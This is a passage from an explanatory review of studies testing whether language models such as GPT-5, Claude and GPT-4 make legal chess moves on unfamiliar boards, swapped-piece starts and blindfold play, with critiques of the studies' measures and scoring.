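A reasoning setting controls how much working a model writes out before it answers. At the moderate setting, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in the first two groups, and its error rate on random boards was 12.4%, down from 65.0% with minimal reasoning. The change between model generations was much smaller, with that rate falling from 67.6% for GPT-4o to 65.0% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues infer that progress is slowing where positions are unfamiliar, but that holds only for models answering with almost no working.

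They also argue that reasoning helps less in unfamiliar positions. GPT-5 used an average of about 3,400 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) on common positions, 11,800 on 20-ply positions and 17,000 on random boards. Reasoning reduced the average loss in move quality by 77%, 85% and 65% respectively, or by 22.5%, 7.2% and 3.8% per 1,000 tokens. The researchers take this as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation.

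The per-token comparison can't support this conclusion. No reduction can exceed 100%, so even perfect play on random boards would have scored only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens, about a quarter of the figure for common positions. GPT-5 thought longer about harder boards, as a person would, which lowered its score on this measure. The total reductions are more informative, and the largest came in the unfamiliar 20-ply positions.

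### Positions in check

Random boards are unfamiliar, but they also put the player to move in check much more often, in 54% of cases compared with 3.4% of 20-ply positions and 0.4% of common ones. A player in check has few legal moves, and the chess model that Toshniwal and colleagues trained on transcripts often failed to find one.

Pleiss and colleagues describe a random board in which White is in check and has a pawn one step from promotion. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured something with a knight, but both moves were illegal because they left White in check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning responded to the check with a legal but bad move.

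The researchers report separate error rates for random boards with and without a check.

| Model | In check | Not in check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 21.9% | 0.9% |

Positions in check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that much of the rise in error rates comes from these positions, but add that the rates still rise without them. For GPT-4o, the error rate in positions without a check rose 19 percentage points, from 32.7% in the 20-ply group to 51.7% on random boards. With checks included, it rose at least 35 points.

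GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made two mistakes on 230 boards (0.9%), compared with none in 483 positions of the 20-ply group. That difference could easily be due to chance. At that reasoning level, GPT-5 therefore had almost no trouble with unfamiliar arrangements of pieces unless the king was under attack.

Checks on random boards seem to be harder than other checks. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning gave a legal reply to all 17 checks in the 20-ply group. At the 21.9% failure rate seen on random boards, the chance of that would be only about 1.5%. Checks on random boards may be harder because the positions are unfamiliar, but a king surrounded by scattered pieces may also have fewer legal escapes, and 17 positions are too few to decide between these explanations.

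### Familiarity or difficulty

The step from common to 20-ply positions supports the researchers' view better than the more dramatic step to random boards. Common and 20-ply positions both have nearly all their pieces, and the 20-ply positions allow slightly more legal moves on average (31 compared with 26), which should make a legal move easier to guess. Only 17 of the 20-ply positions involve a check, so checks can explain at most 3.4 points of Claude's 15-point rise.

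The two groups still differ in how many moves have been played. In the first few moves of a game, most pieces stand on or near their starting squares, so there is little to get wrong. Ten random moves by each side scatter the pieces. Popular positions from move ten of well-known openings would be a fairer comparison, and they should exist, since some known opening lines are much longer than that.

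Pleiss and colleagues concede that their study is observational and cannot isolate the effect of familiarity. They argue that an odd structure is what makes a position unfamiliar, so nobody could build unfamiliar positions that are otherwise like familiar ones. This goes too far, because they themselves propose future work on rare but reachable positions with the same material and number of legal moves as common ones. That test would remove some of the most obvious differences between the positions, though not all of them.

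Their better reply to the objection that people also do worse on strange boards is that checking whether a move is legal is a short, fully specified procedure, so someone who knows the rules should become slower on a strange board but not less accurate. They cite an experiment in which novice and expert chess players looked for double checks, with the pieces shown as normal symbols or as letters. The letters slowed the players down, but error rates stayed below 1%. That experiment changed how the pieces looked, not how they were arranged, and nobody has tested people on the 500 random boards. The argument also applies best to a model that has time to carry out the procedure, since one that must answer almost at once is more like a person who has to move after a glance.

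### Unfinished answers and notation

The Claude figures have a separate problem. Pleiss and colleagues limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens, and 201 of its 1,500 answers reached the limit, 200 of them on random boards. In all 201, Claude had begun to reason in ordinary text instead of giving the short structured answer the prompt required. The researchers scored any answer without a usable move as illegal. Unreadable answers made up 14.4% of Claude's total, compared with 0.47% of Gemini's and 0.67% of GPT-5's with minimal reasoning.

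The researchers defend this scoring because the prompt defined any other format as a failure. That is reasonable for a test of following instructions, but an unfinished answer is no evidence that Claude would have broken the rules of chess. Excluding the unfinished answers lowers Claude's error rate on random boards from 72.0% to 54.3%. As the researchers note, the lower figure isn't an estimate of what Claude would have done without the limit, because Claude probably wrote more about the boards it found hard. Even if Claude had gone on to give a legal move in all 200 unfinished cases, its error rate would have been about 33%, nearly twice its 17.0% in 20-ply positions, so the rise is real, though its size is very uncertain.

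Error rates also depend on the output notation. In the 20-ply group, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave an illegal move 21% of the time in UCI but about 29% of the time in book notation, within the same answers. Book notation requires extra care because a player with two knights that can reach the same square has to specify which one moves, and the scoring program rejects an ambiguous answer. GPT-3.5, however, made more mistakes in UCI. Error rates rose from group to group in both notations, so the choice of notation doesn't affect the main finding, but a difference of a few percentage points between two models means little.

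### Swapping the knights and bishops

Researchers can also make chess unfamiliar to a model by changing the rules, without knowing what it was trained on. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) told models to imagine a chessboard with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped. They then gave each model a four-move opening and asked whether it was legal.

In the normal arrangement, White can open by moving a knight from g1 to f3. When the knights and bishops are swapped, a bishop stands on g1 and a knight on f1. No knight can then reach f3 in one move, but the knight on f1 can reach g3. The test used 400 computer-generated openings, half legal only from the normal start and half only from the swapped one. The correct answer therefore always depended on which arrangement applied, and guessing would score 50%.

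| Model | Normal start | Swapped | Normal, step by step | Swapped, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 50.0% | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.1% | 54.4% | 60.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.2% | 50.0% | 60.2% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 48.0% | 51.5% | 48.5% | 51.2% |

The last two columns give scores for models prompted to reason step by step. All the models date from 2023 and had little of the training in long reasoning that later models received, so these scores are only of historical interest.

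GPT-4 was the only model that judged normal openings well, but after the swap it scored 53.6%, which is within the range of chance for 400 questions. It had processed the instruction, at least on the surface, since it was right every time Wu and colleagues asked where the knights and bishops stood. It also didn't simply keep applying the normal rules, because a model that did so would have got nearly every question wrong that it had got right before, and would have scored about 12%. GPT-4's answers therefore changed, but not in line with the new rules. The totals don't show whether it answered haphazardly or called almost everything illegal, since either would score about 50%.

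This design avoids the main weakness of random boards. A swapped opening has as many pieces as a normal one, and the pieces move in the same way. Wu and colleagues still warn that an altered task may be harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation. They also warn of the opposite error. The swapped arrangement is one of the 960 starts in Chess960, so the models may have seen games that begin from it. (The chess-trained transformer described earlier chose legal moves on about 96% of those starts, though it was shown the board.)

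The prompt may also have been too brief. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on addition in unfamiliar number bases. GPT-4 got 38.6% of two-digit sums right in base 9, and 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. They didn't try adding worked examples for chess. They conclude from eleven such tasks that a model can do some reasoning and some recitation.

### Seeing the board and following the moves

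Pleiss and colleagues gave every position as a FEN string and acknowledge that they tried no other input format. An unfamiliar FEN string may break into more and rarer tokens than a familiar one. They argue that a model with flexible reasoning should handle this, and that failing to would itself be a form of dependence on familiar patterns. But a model that misreads the board and then applies the rules correctly has a different problem from one that hasn't learned the rules.

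In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) asked models for a move in 1,000 positions from games between language models, and varied how they presented the positions. In one format, the model received the board as a FEN string. In another, called blindfold, it received only the moves so far, as a conversation averaging 47 turns, and had to work out the board itself. The table gives the share of moves that were legal.

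| Model | Board given | Blindfold | Blindfold, with a list of legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% | 98.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% | 96.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2% | 75.3% | 96.1% |

The first four models reason at length before answering, and all of them did worse without a board. The last three, which Liu and colleagues did not run as reasoning models, did as well or better with only the moves. Online chess games usually circulate as lists of moves, so this may be another effect of familiarity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained nine points when the board was removed and Doubao lost 47, so a legality score for one kind of input doesn't carry over to another.

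In another test, Liu and colleagues showed models a board and asked for every legal move of the piece on a given square. Doubao listed 99.9% of the legal moves, and 99.9% of the moves it listed were legal, so its 43.6% in blindfold play can't be due to mistakes about how the pieces move. Liu and colleagues found attempts to rebuild the board from the conversation in its blindfold answers, and it failed more often in longer games.

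GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B mostly seemed to base their blindfold answers on the last move, without rebuilding the board, and the length of the game made little difference to how often their moves were legal. If that is how they chose, a shortcut based on recent moves was enough to produce a legal move about three times in four. However, a model's written explanation may not reflect how it chose its move. Asking for the board position would be a more direct test. *ChessQA* (2025) describes one such benchmark, PGN2FEN, which requires a model to turn a list of moves into the exact position, and reports that it exposes failures in long sequences.

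As the last column of the table shows, making a legal move means little when the prompt lists the legal moves, because the model only has to copy one. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of full games, each model played 30 games as Black against a program that moved at random. At every turn, the model could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves, and it lost the game if it repeatedly failed to give a valid command.

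| Models | Games lost through invalid answers | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 reasoning models | 24.4% | 45.4% |
| Average of 29 other models | 71.9% | 0.7% |
| o3, medium reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 3.3% |

GPT-4o never lost through an invalid answer, although its games lasted about 195 plies on average and an opponent who plays random moves soon produces unusual positions. In the tests by Pleiss and colleagues, another version of GPT-4o broke the rules in 28% of positions after only 20 random plies. The list of legal moves and the chance to try again after a mistake probably account for most of the difference.

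DeepSeek-R1's 60% failure rate exaggerates its unreliability, because one failed turn loses the whole game. The model made about 44 moves per game, so losing 18 of 30 games this way amounts to roughly one failed turn in 74. Kolasani and colleagues designed this stage to test whether models can follow instructions through a whole game, and a model can fail it despite knowing the rules of chess.
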